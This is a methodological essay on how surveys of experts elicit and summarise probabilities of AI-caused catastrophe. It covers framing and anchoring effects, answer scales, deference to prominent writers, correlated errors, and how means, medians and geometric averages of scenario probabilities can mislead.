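Karger and colleagues (2023) report the most extreme framing effect in this field. In an experiment separate from their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and experts forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another, they asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Some of the graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of graduates asked in the ordinary way. A reduction of that size would turn ESPAI's 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

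If AI researchers reacted in the same way, ESPAI's extinction figures would mean very little. AI Impacts considers the possibility that people who write 5% really mean something tiny, and gives four reasons for doubting it:

- Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how they would get to 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. If 5% really means almost nothing, either these answers do too, or there are many people with high estimates and hardly any with moderate ones. Both would be strange.
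- The effect is extreme and surprising. Even if it is real, the lower answers may be no more reliable than the usual ones.
- People who think about AI risk for years come across plenty of other rare events. If such comparisons lowered estimates for good, these people would give lower numbers than everyone else, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher.

The first two are strong arguments against confusion about small numbers, but they don't rule out anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards a number they have just seen. The last is weaker than it looks, because people who think about AI risk for years tend to be those who already found it worrying. Grace and colleagues expect experts with quantitative training to be less susceptible, which is plausible, but their survey didn't test it.

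Anchoring also casts doubt on the low estimates. Someone who has just read about a lightning strike may think of 1 in 300,000 as a normal risk, and the "1 in X" format encourages people to enter a large X. If the examples had been a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a six and a 1 in 2 chance of tossing heads, the estimates might have been higher. The experiment changed the examples and the answer format together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

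Katja Grace wrote in October 2025 that, as far as she knew, the effect had been observed only once. A repeat among AI researchers would be easy to design. It would randomly assign them to four groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples, "1 in X" without examples, and "1 in X" with examples. An effect close to a millionfold would be obvious with a few dozen people in each group.

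This problem affects questions about overall risk much more than questions about scenarios. A respondent can lower their estimate of extinction risk to one in a million, but when they divide 100% among six options, they must give at least one of them about 17% or more. Rare-event examples could lower the estimates for some scenarios relative to others but couldn't lower them all.

### The 2020 answer scale

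Respondents to the 2020 scenario survey estimated the overall probability of an existential catastrophe by choosing from a list of percentages. Fourteen of the options were below 10%, and only two were above 90%.

A list like this can influence the answers. In *Response Scales*, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1985) asked 132 German adults how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a scale that ran in half-hour steps from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". For the others, the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours" and the highest "more than four and a half hours". Of those given the first scale, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours a day, compared with 37.5% of those given the second. People don't keep exact records of their viewing, so they used the scale as a clue to what was normal and placed themselves accordingly.

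Experts estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe are even less able to know the answer. Someone unsure whether to say 5% or 25% could reasonably infer from fourteen options below 10% that the organisers expected a low number. This would lower the overall estimate, and may be another reason the 2020 median was so much lower than the 2021 median, when respondents typed their own numbers.

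Offering many low values makes sense because 0.1% and 5% differ by a factor of fifty, which a scale with steps of five points couldn't show. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe disagrees just as sharply with someone who gives it 0.1%, and showing that difference would take as many values above 90% as below 10%. The organisers offered only two values above 90%, so pessimists couldn't express their estimates as precisely as optimists could.

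The effect on the scenario results depends on whether those questions used the same list. The published medians fit either possibility, since people who type their own numbers also tend to choose multiples of five. If respondents did pick from the list, its many low options could have pulled all the named scenarios towards similar low values and helped keep any one from standing out as the most likely. This effect would be limited because the answers had to total 100%, so any probability withheld from the named scenarios had to go to "other scenarios". The list also can't have prevented all high estimates, since every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent.

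A free number box avoids suggesting an answer but needs clear units. In the 2021 survey, some people gave answers such as 0.019, 0.26 and 0.73, which few lists of preset options would include. But two respondents typed percentages, such as 80 and 15, while others typed fractions, and another respondent gave ranges, including one from 0.1 to 0.9. The organiser could tell what 80 meant, but 0.5 would be much harder to interpret because it could mean an even chance or one in two hundred. Putting a percent sign next to the box and showing respondents "1 in 200" or "1 in 2" after they type a number would prevent most of these errors.

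### Worry, probability and free answers

Organisers can also let people answer in their own words. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 edition of ESPAI, by contrast, 46% of researchers said that one scenario in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% said the same of another.

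Portfolio points out that these figures are compatible because the surveys used different samples and methods. ESPAI's respondents rated 11 scenarios one by one and could be extremely concerned about all of them, whereas a person can have only one main concern. ESPAI also described the scenarios, while the open question recorded what came to mind. Somebody who hadn't thought for months about AI systems with the wrong goals could still rate the idea as very concerning when they saw it.

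Respondents also tend to stay within a supplied list. Grace and colleagues let respondents add a scenario, and only 115 of about 1,345 did so. Three quarters of those 115 said their scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, so most of the additions were not trivial. Free answers avoid this limit, but analysts then have to decide whether "losing control of AI" or "AI weapons" counts as existential risk. The share of answers that count could be 3% under a strict reading and several times that under a generous one.

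The sample is another reason to be cautious about the 3%. According to AI Impacts, the response rate was about 4%, the researchers chose the survey population themselves without making clear how, and they excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. They also don't appear to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, so it isn't neutral, but such a low response rate would be a concern in any survey.

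Even with a perfect sample, the 3% wouldn't show how likely researchers think an existential catastrophe is. How much a risk worries someone depends on at least two quantities:

concern ≈ probability × how bad the outcome would be

The concern a person names also depends on how soon the harm would come, whether anyone could prevent it, and whether it touches their own work. Suppose every researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% and is certain that AI-generated disinformation will damage elections. They could all name disinformation as their main concern, because it is happening now and they can do something about it. Nobody would then name existential risk, even though most people would find a 10% chance of extinction alarming. So if 3% of respondents name existential risk, we can't infer an upper limit on the probability the other 97% would give it.

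A high concern rating doesn't necessarily mean that experts think a scenario is likely or severe. In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Grace and colleagues warn that people may rate a scenario as concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that their data can't separate these reasons. In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24 risks when experts picked their top three concerns, but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk outside someone's own expertise may seem more salient, or that experts care about things the survey's severity scale didn't capture.

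Comparisons between opinion polls mix up expecting and worrying in the same way. Grace and colleagues list four results on jobs. In a Gallup poll, 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a Harvard Harris poll, 68% were concerned about mass unemployment, and in a YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs. In ESPAI, 47% were concerned that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless. Grace and colleagues suggest that people consider more extreme outcomes less likely, which might partly explain the differences. This fits the highest and lowest figures but not the middle two, where more people were concerned about the more extreme outcome, mass unemployment. The polls also reached different populations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording.

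### Testing the wording when the field is small

Before fielding a survey, the organisers should interview test respondents while they fill it in and think aloud. Both AI Impacts and the 2020 organisers did this, but at least one respondent in 2020 still didn't know whether to count catastrophes caused by too little AI. The number of interviews is part of the problem. If one person in ten misreads a question in a particular way, the chance that none of ten testers does so is

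0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about ten walkthroughs would miss the misreading a third of the time. Twenty would miss it about 12% of the time. It also helps to ask each tester for one case they counted and one they left out, since people don't always notice that they have made a choice.

Comments on the 2021 survey show how much a question's wording can affect the answer. One respondent answered 50% to one question but said that on the most plausible narrow reading it might be 15%. Another answered 56% but said that the literal wording would make it 38%. The gap between each person's two figures is larger than most of the differences between scenarios that anyone has tried to explain.

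During the survey itself, organisers should randomly assign at least two versions of the most important questions, though a small field limits what they can learn from this. For the usual 95% standard and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of respondents needed for each version is roughly

*n* ≈ 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

Answers to ESPAI's extinction questions have a standard deviation of around 24 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points between means, like the one between the general question and the control question, would take about 1,000 people per version. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 90 per version, which is more people than answered the 2020 survey. Scenario estimates may vary less, but an organiser with 75 replies can expect to detect only large effects, and failing to detect one isn't evidence that the wording has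 no effect.

Organisers could test the wording first on a larger group, such as machine-learning researchers, and assume that AI safety researchers react similarly. They could also show each person both versions, well apart and in random order, which needs fewer people because each person's two answers can be compared. But people who remember their first answer may adjust the second to match, which would make the answers more coherent but understate the framing effect.

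For probabilities, the best default is a plain number box with a percent sign. It should accept decimals, and the instructions shouldn't include sample answers, since any number in them could become an anchor. If the organisers want to know whether examples of rare events affect answers, they can add them to a version given to randomly chosen respondents.

They should then publish the result for every version next to its exact wording. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* shows how a paraphrase can mislead. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario. The organisers corrected the description after a reader objected. The two can differ widely. Someone who is sure that progress will fall halfway between "moderate" and "rapid" might predict that half the panel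 will choose each, without thinking that there is a 50% chance of rapid progress.

Grace and colleagues report in their abstract that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on which of four questions was asked. That range is 13 points wide, while the margin of error for any one question is between 2 and 4 points.

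## Reducing the influence of prominent writers

Randomly assigning question wordings can show how wording affects answers, but it can't undo influences that reached every respondent before the survey began. In a small field, many of these influences come from a few prominent writers. They supply, and often name, the scenarios that organisers ask about. Colleagues adopt their opinions. Respondents who disagree with what they think is the accepted view may also hesitate to say so, even anonymously.

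### Scenarios with famous names

The organisers of the 2020 survey chose five scenarios for their prominence. Three took their names from Bostrom's book or Christiano's essay, while the other two, war and misuse, were not tied to a particular writer. Anyone who gave "Superintelligence" a low estimate knew they were rejecting Bostrom's idea.

A famous name could raise or lower respondents' estimates. Respect for Christiano might have raised the estimates for his two scenarios, and years of published criticism might have lowered the estimate for Bostrom's. A title also reminds people of a whole book when the question is about one paragraph. The organisers thought the scenario in the question was the one most people remembered from Bostrom's book, but they later had doubts about using the title.

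Prominence probably also affected who answered, because the one-hour rule is much easier to meet for a scenario that somebody has written a book about. A scenario without a well-known advocate was unlikely to become an option, and if it had, few people would have been qualified to rate it.

Organisers could measure the effect of the scenario names by giving half the respondents neutral ones, such as "one AI system takes control". But with 75 replies, the test would probably not detect an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points, which is as large as some of the 2020 medians. Since neutral names have no drawbacks, organisers may as well use them for everyone.

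### Counting one opinion many times

Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that a catastrophe would be a takeover by a single AI system. Going only by their own reasoning, a prominent writer says 70% and the other nine say 10%, so the mean is 16%. These are their independent impressions, meaning what they would believe before adjusting for what others think. But the nine know that the writer has studied the question for years, so each moves halfway towards the writer's figure, to 40%. A survey that records these all-things-considered views would find a mean of 43%, and the writer's opinion would have 55% of the weight in that average instead of 10%.

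All nine acted reasonably, since someone who has to make a decision should listen to people who know more. But an organiser who averages the answers overcounts the writer's opinion, because it has already influenced everyone else's.

One survey gives some evidence of how common such deference is, though it asked about when advanced AI would arrive rather than about catastrophe. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong said whom they deferred to most on this question. The most frequent answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on the subject. Anyone could take part, and the people who ran the survey suspected that it attracted those who had formed their own views, partly because it is "cool" to have them. They also suspected that some of the less famous people named were themselves deferring to the more famous ones, in which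 case the tallies would understate deference.

People may not notice that they are deferring. In the comments on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, one reader argued that technical reasons are often an excuse. Someone hears that AI is a certain number of years away because of some technical fact and thinks the fact changed their view, when they have just trusted the speaker. Clarke, one of the 2020 organisers, replied that he had done this many times himself.

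The 2020 results provide no evidence that respondents all deferred to Bostrom. If they had, the "Superintelligence" scenario would have ranked highest, and 69% of respondents would probably not have lowered their estimate for it. But respondents could have deferred to several writers who disagreed with one another, or moved away from Bostrom's view because people they respected had done so.

### Answers that feel embarrassing

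The respondent who recalled feeling uneasy about the 2020 survey still reported their real figures, giving 65% to things that they expected a number of reputable colleagues to give only 10%. But after two conversations with people they thought would find high probabilities off-putting, the respondent noticed that they had unintentionally quoted unusually low chances of advanced AI arriving within ten years.

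Bensinger suggested that this is partly because a person who calls a risk likely sounds like a prophet of doom, while one who calls it unlikely but worth worrying about sounds like a careful scientist. If that were the main influence on published figures, though, anonymous surveys should give higher estimates than people give under their own names. Another commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's. Embarrassment may affect some people, but it doesn't explain the lower figures in anonymous surveys.

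The effect of prominent writers on a survey's results would depend on the summary statistic used. If 15 of the 75 respondents in 2020 had reported 40% overall risk when they believed 65%, the mean would have been 5 points too low. The median would have stayed at 10%, because both 40% and 65% are above it.

The pressure can also push estimates up, so organisers can't assume that the error always goes one way. Among people who consider catastrophe likely, an answer as low as 5% is embarrassing. When respondents divide probability among scenarios, they may worry about seeming naive or out of date, and which scenarios seem out of date changes with fashion.

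### The 2026 summit survey

These influences are hard to separate afterwards, as a more recent survey shows. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered questions about risks and priorities. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't specify AI as the cause.

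They also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to set up something like a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern, averaged −0.14.

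Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas. He said the organisers then gave the invitees memos by some of the most central people in that group, polled them, and presented the result as what leaders of the field think. The reading list included several widely read memos in which high-status authors argued for giving priority to AI-enabled human takeover. Kulveit guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

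The organiser who replied accepted that the guest list was selective and that some people took the survey after reading the memos and the agenda, but he thought the effect was smaller than Kulveit implied. The memo platform had begun ranking memos by attendees' votes soon after it opened. Memos about risks from aligned AI did well, while some that the organisers had picked out did not. He had also started the survey partly because he kept hearing disagreements about how the field used its resources, and he reasoned that many people must already have considered the question. He thought it likely that many had answered before reading the memos, but he didn't have the full data.

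The votes are weak evidence of the memos' influence, because attendees might have voted for a memo they already agreed with or one that had just persuaded them. If the survey software recorded when each reply arrived, the organisers could get better evidence by comparing people who answered before the memos came out with those who answered later. A large difference would support Kulveit, and a small one would suggest that the memos changed little, but it would not address his complaint about the guest list.

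Another commenter named five groups that he thought had distinct views on existential risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter cared less about how many people came from each group than about whether the few strongest critics of the consensus had been invited. So few critics would have little effect on an average in any case. If three of 59 respondents answered −2 instead of +0.78, the mean would fall by only about 0.14.

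The question about resources was also ambiguous. Respondents had to say whether the field should do more or less "on the current margin", meaning with the next bit of money or staff time. Kulveit suspected that some people imagined the whole field growing and voted for more of nearly everything, while others imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another. One respondent said they had focused on which problems seemed most neglected. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the most likely route to catastrophe could still vote to spend less on it because it already gets so much attention.

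This matters most for the slight lean against work on misaligned AI. If all 59 people answered, an average of −0.14 means their scores added up to −8, so the average would have been zero if eight of those who chose "less" had chosen "the same". The lean also came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work. The support for work on AI-enabled human takeover is too strong to be an accident of interpretation, but respondents were supporting a change in spending, which doesn't mean they thought human takeover more likely than AI takeover.

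### A talk at Harvard

The memos at the summit may or may not have changed people's answers. Kestin and Soares (2026) give some idea of how much a single exposure can change them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

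Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 people present, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up a whole range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which makes the change look about three times as large. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down. The shift depended strongly on how much they had already heard about the subject:

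| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all. The drop among experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance. The 42 people in the two most familiar groups moved up by only about 1 point on average. This is mildly reassuring for a survey of researchers, since one talk or memo probably won't much change the answers of people who know the arguments. The result doesn't measure the effect of reading the same few writers for ten years.

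The poll had no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a case for alarm may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates, although the poll was anonymous. People who found the talk unconvincing may also have been more likely to leave without answering the second survey. That survey came right after the event, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted.

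The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their answers averaged 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who answered a similar question in ESPAI in 2023. The wording, answer format and dates differed, so the 34-point gap doesn't reflect self-selection alone, but it is more than five times the effect of the talk. If the same holds for other events, self-selection should be a bigger concern for organisers who poll attendees than the influence of the talks.

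### How many independent judgements 75 answers contain

Both kinds of influence matter to anyone who uses the average answer as evidence about the world. Averaging works because people make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. If people share a mistake because they all read the same book, it stays in the average no matter how many of them answer.

When *n* experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

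effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be remarkably low. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) wrote in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that an extra expert whose errors correlate with everyone else's usually adds very little.

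The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of *n* correlated estimates has variance

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

while the average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number. For the 75 respondents of 2020, the 135 invitees and the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI, the results would be:

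| Correlation between errors | 75 experts | 135 experts | 2,778 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 135 | 2,778 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts who report probabilities. If the correlation is 0.2, even a survey of everyone in the field gives no more information than five independent experts would.

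The 2020 respondents could have shared many errors even though they disagreed widely, because *r*, the correlation between their errors, can't be estimated from the spread of their answers. Suppose each person's error has a standard deviation of 20 points and *r* is 0.2. The shared part of the error then has a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the individual part about 18. Readers of the survey see only the individual part, which looks like healthy disagreement. The average of 75 such answers would typically miss the truth by about 9 points, compared with 2 if all the errors were independent.

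Nobody knows the value of *r* for these surveys, because calculating it requires the true answers. The figures of 0.05 and 0.2 only illustrate how quickly the effective number falls. Organisers could roughly estimate *r* by asking the same experts many questions that will resolve within a year or two, such as how well AI systems will do on a given test, and checking whether their errors tend to go in the same direction. Experts might share more errors about catastrophes than about test scores, though, because they get less feedback on those forecasts.

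The influence of prominent writers doesn't reduce a survey's value as a record of opinion. If all 75 respondents had copied one writer, the survey would still accurately record what 75 researchers thought, and readers could rely on it to judge which research the field was likely to support. The margins of error for the opinions of the people invited would also stay the same. Such influence weakens only the inference from "researchers put 16% on this scenario" to "the chance is about 16%".

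The formula also treats every pair of experts alike, which is unrealistic if a few people have most of the influence. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, studies experts who see some of their colleagues' forecasts, average them with their own and report the result. If 75 experts with independent errors sit in a circle and each consults the two people next to them, everyone's original forecast counts equally in the final average, so it is as accurate as it would have been without any consultation. If 74 of them instead consult only one central expert, who consults everybody, that person's original forecast makes up 49% of the final average, which is then about as accurate as the average of four independent forecasts.

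Fernandes finds that, among sparse connected networks, this star shape distorts the average most, while networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts distort it least. The harm from discussion before a survey therefore depends on who listens to whom, and is greatest when everyone listens to the same person.

### Good arguments or deference

Defenders of the field can reply that researchers agree because the arguments are good. Geologists agree about plate tectonics, and nobody thinks they should disregard what they have read to make their opinions independent. This is a fair point, and it is compatible with the formula, because a good argument can make everyone's errors more alike but also much smaller. If reading it cuts the typical error from 20 points to 5 and raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5, the 75 experts provide only about as much information as two independent ones,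 but their average still typically misses by less than 4 points.

The reply works only if the argument is sound, and agreement among its readers can't establish that. Geologists also have measurements that would have exposed a mistake. Researchers who study AI catastrophes have far less to check their conclusions against, so a persuasive error could go uncorrected for a long time.

Some evidence would help distinguish people who accept a writer's argument from people who defer to the writer. The first group should be able to name the premise they find least certain and say how their estimate would change if it were false. The second group will find this harder, and are more likely to change their estimate when the writer announces a new opinion without new reasons. The argument would also gain support if people who had never read the writer reached the same conclusion on their own.

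Organisers could test this more directly by randomly assigning people to read the argument with the author's name, the argument without it, the author's conclusion with the name but no argument, or nothing relevant. If the anonymous argument changed people's estimates as much as the signed one, and the conclusion alone changed nobody's, deference would be a poor explanation. The Harvard study doesn't allow this comparison because its audience heard the reasons from the speaker himself. Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs, but trusting a confident speaker could also have made them more confident.

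### What organisers can ask

The most useful change is to ask respondents for separate numbers for their independent impression and their all-things-considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account. One commenter on Bensinger's 2021 survey predicted that the all-things-considered views would be closer together than the independent impressions. If so, the difference in spread would roughly measure deference. The average of the independent impressions is usually the better starting point for estimating the real risk, since it counts each person's reasoning once, while the all-things-considered views are better for predicting what the field will do.

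Respondents can't perfectly separate their own view from the one they reach by deferring to others. In *Broad timelines*, an online discussion of AI forecasts, one forecaster writes in a footnote that he usually states probabilities closer to his non-deferring view, to avoid "deference cascades". He adds that the two are hard to disentangle, because his views come from talking to many different people. Respondents may also exaggerate their independence. Asking for both numbers, even if the answers are imperfect, is still better than asking for just one and leaving each respondent to decide which the organiser wants.

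Asking for both numbers for six options would require twelve answers instead of six, which is a lot for busy people. Organisers could ask for the second number only for the option each respondent rated highest, but this would miss deference that lowers an estimate. Choosing the option at random would be fairer if there are enough respondents.

The timing is easier to control. A conference survey should close before anyone has seen the agenda or the reading list. If the organisers also want to measure the effect of discussion, they can repeat the survey afterwards and publish both sets of answers. Studies that show experts each other's answers between rounds, as the 2025 Delphi study did, should report the first round separately, so that readers can see what the experts answered before they saw the other responses.

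After the probability questions, a survey could ask respondents which of a dozen well-known books and essays they have read, and have them name up to three people whose opinions influenced their answers. Asking these questions last keeps the names from influencing the estimates. Comparing an essay's readers with non-readers can't prove influence, since people choose what to read. But if 60 of 75 respondents name the same person, their estimates shouldn't count as 75 independent pieces of evidence.

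## Summarising the answers without hiding disagreement

Survey organisers have to reduce several hundred probabilities to a few figures that people will read. The 2020 scenario survey is best known for finding that no named scenario dominated, a result that comes from comparing one average per option.

### Three ways to have no front-runner

Six options get equal means if every respondent is undecided and gives each one sixth. They can also get equal means if respondents hold firm but opposed views that cancel out, or if some people are certain, some have no idea, and the rest lean towards one scenario or another.

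If all the experts are undecided, none of them has found a convincing reason to favour any scenario, and one good piece of research might change the whole group's views. If they instead form six camps, each certain of a different scenario, at most one camp is right, and finding out which premise divides them would be more useful.

The mean for each of six options is 16.7% if every respondent gives each option one sixth, and also if six equal camps each give 100% to a different option. The mean absolute deviation (the average distance of the answers from their mean) is zero in the first case and about 28 points in the second. In the 2020 figures, it ranged from 9 to 18 points and was 13 for "Superintelligence". The maximum is 28 only for an option with a mean of one sixth. For an option with mean *m*, the deviation is largest when a share *m* of respondents answer 100% and everyone else answers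 0%, which gives 2*m*(1 − *m*). "Other scenarios" averaged 25%, so its maximum was 37.5 points. If the 18-point deviation belonged to that option, as seems likely, it was about half the maximum, not the two thirds that a maximum of 28 would imply.

These figures put the 2020 respondents somewhere between the two extremes, but they don't identify the mixture. The last two groups in this table both have a deviation of 13 points:

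| Group | Mean for each option | Mean absolute deviation | Sum of the six medians | Uncertainty due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives each option one sixth | 16.7% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Six equal camps, each certain of one option | 16.7% | 28 points | 0% | 100% |
| 47% are certain, in six equal camps, and 53% give each option one sixth | 16.7% | 13 points | 100% | 47% |
| Everyone gives a favourite 56% and the others about 9% each, with equal numbers favouring each option | 16.7% | 13 points | 53% | 22% |

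An organiser who has the individual answers can separate these two groups with the measure in the last column. For each respondent, square the six probabilities, add the squares and subtract the total from 1. The result is the chance that two scenarios drawn at random from that person's probabilities would be different, so it is zero for someone who is certain. Then do the same with the group's mean probabilities:

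share due to disagreement = 1 − (average result for respondents / result for the group's means)

This works only for people who gave an estimate for all six options, but it wouldn't reveal anyone's answers.

Clarke and colleagues didn't publish a measure of this kind, but some of their other figures narrow the possibilities. Since 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, no more than three of the 75 can have split their probability evenly. About half (51%) gave 5% or less to at least two scenarios. If respondents had instead formed six camps, each certain of a different scenario, all of them would have given 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Only 64% did, although some of the rest may have skipped scenarios. Every scenario also received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Nobody can give 70% to two scenarios when the total is 100%, so at least five people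 had a strong favourite.

The 2020 respondents were therefore a mixture, in unknown proportions. They held opposing views, but most probably didn't hold them firmly, since the median certainty was 2 out of 6. Someone can give a scenario a 60% probability and still consider that number little better than a guess.

### Why the medians don't add up

The six medians from 2020 add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although each respondent was dividing 100%.

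Much of the probability missing from the medians is probability that respondents gave to the scenario they consider most likely. When only a minority strongly supports each scenario, the median for that scenario is the answer of someone outside that minority, so it is the same whether the supporters say 30% or 90%. If respondents split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, five sixths of them give any particular option 0%, so every median is zero.

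Adding up the medians for a few related options is just as misleading. Suppose three researchers each think there is a 50% chance that the catastrophe was a takeover, but they expect different kinds:

| | Takeover A | Takeover B | Takeover C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Second researcher | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Third researcher | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
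| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

The three medians add up to 15%, although all three researchers said 50%. The same thing happened in 2020, when the takeover medians added up to 30% to 37.5% but the median total was 50%. A reader who saw only the separate medians would have concluded that most of the risk came from something other than takeover.

Dividing each median by the sum of all six makes them add up to 100%, but it doesn't recover the lost information. It would put takeover between 40% and 48% in 2020, still below the median respondent's total. Organisers should add up each person's answers first, then take the median of the totals.

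### When the choice of average reverses the ranking

Suppose 40% of respondents give scenario X a probability of 50% and five other scenarios 10% each. The remaining 60% give X 5% and the other five 19% each. Each respondent's answers add up to 100%.

| | Scenario X | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23% | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 19% = 15.4% |
| Median | 5% | 19% |
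| Geometric average, rescaled to total 100% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

X ranks first by mean and last by median. The medians happen to add up to 100%, so a reader checking their sum wouldn't notice anything wrong.

Both rankings describe the group correctly. Most respondents consider X the least likely scenario, and the median reflects that. But a large minority think it accounts for half the danger, and someone deciding which research to fund would want to know that too. The 2020 averages for the named scenarios were so close that using a different type of average could easily have changed their order.

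### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The last row of the table uses a geometric average. For each option, this is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* respondents' probabilities, rescaled so that the options add up to 100%. Low answers pull this average down much more than they do the ordinary, arithmetic mean.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the arguments for each way of combining probabilities. Two requirements seem modest: the group's probability for an event should depend only on individuals' probabilities for that event, and if everyone has the same opinions, the group should have them too. One result the paper covers, proved in the early 1980s, is that when there are more than two possibilities, only arithmetic averages, weighted or unweighted, satisfy both requirements and always produce valid probabilities. Medians taken option by option satisfy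 both requirements, so they must sometimes fail to be valid probabilities, as they did in 2020.

Each expert's weight also has to be the same for every scenario. Dietrich and List point out that the combined probabilities may not add up otherwise, for example if governance researchers get more weight on war and technical researchers get more on takeover. The 2020 survey's one-hour rule made the weights vary, because anyone who skipped a scenario had a weight of zero in its average and a positive weight in the others.

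Arithmetic averaging has another advantage for scenario surveys. An organiser can't change the group's probability for one event by adding or removing other events, unless the longer or shorter list changes respondents' own answers about that event.

Dietrich and List nevertheless conclude that the arithmetic mean is justified as a fair representation of people's opinions and not as the best estimate of the truth. One of their reasons is that the result can depend on whether people take new information into account before or after the averaging. This matters for the scenario survey because it asked respondents to assume that a catastrophe had happened. Suppose one researcher puts the overall risk at 1% and thinks 80% of it comes from war, while another puts it at 60% and thinks 20% of it comes from war:

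- If they assume a catastrophe first and the organiser then averages their answers, war gets (80% + 20%) / 2 = 50%.
- If the organiser first averages their absolute risks, war has (0.8% + 12%) / 2 = 6.4% and catastrophe of any kind has 30.5%. War's share is then 6.4 / 30.5, or about 21%.

The second method gives more weight to people who think a catastrophe is likely. Neither method is wrong, but a reader who multiplied the average share by the average overall risk would get an absolute risk from war of about 15%, more than twice the two researchers' actual average of 6.4%. The 2020 organisers asked for both numbers, so they could have worked out each respondent's absolute risk for each scenario and published the averages.

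Geometric averaging gives war 50% in either order. According to Dietrich and List, it suits people who have the same information but interpret it differently. This fairly describes researchers who have all read the same essays. Its drawback is that a single answer of 0% eliminates a scenario, however likely everyone else considers it. With six camps, each certain of its answer, every option gets 0% from somebody, so the geometric average doesn't exist. Organisers who want to use geometric averaging have to replace zeros with some small number, and the choice between 1% and 0.01% can change the result.

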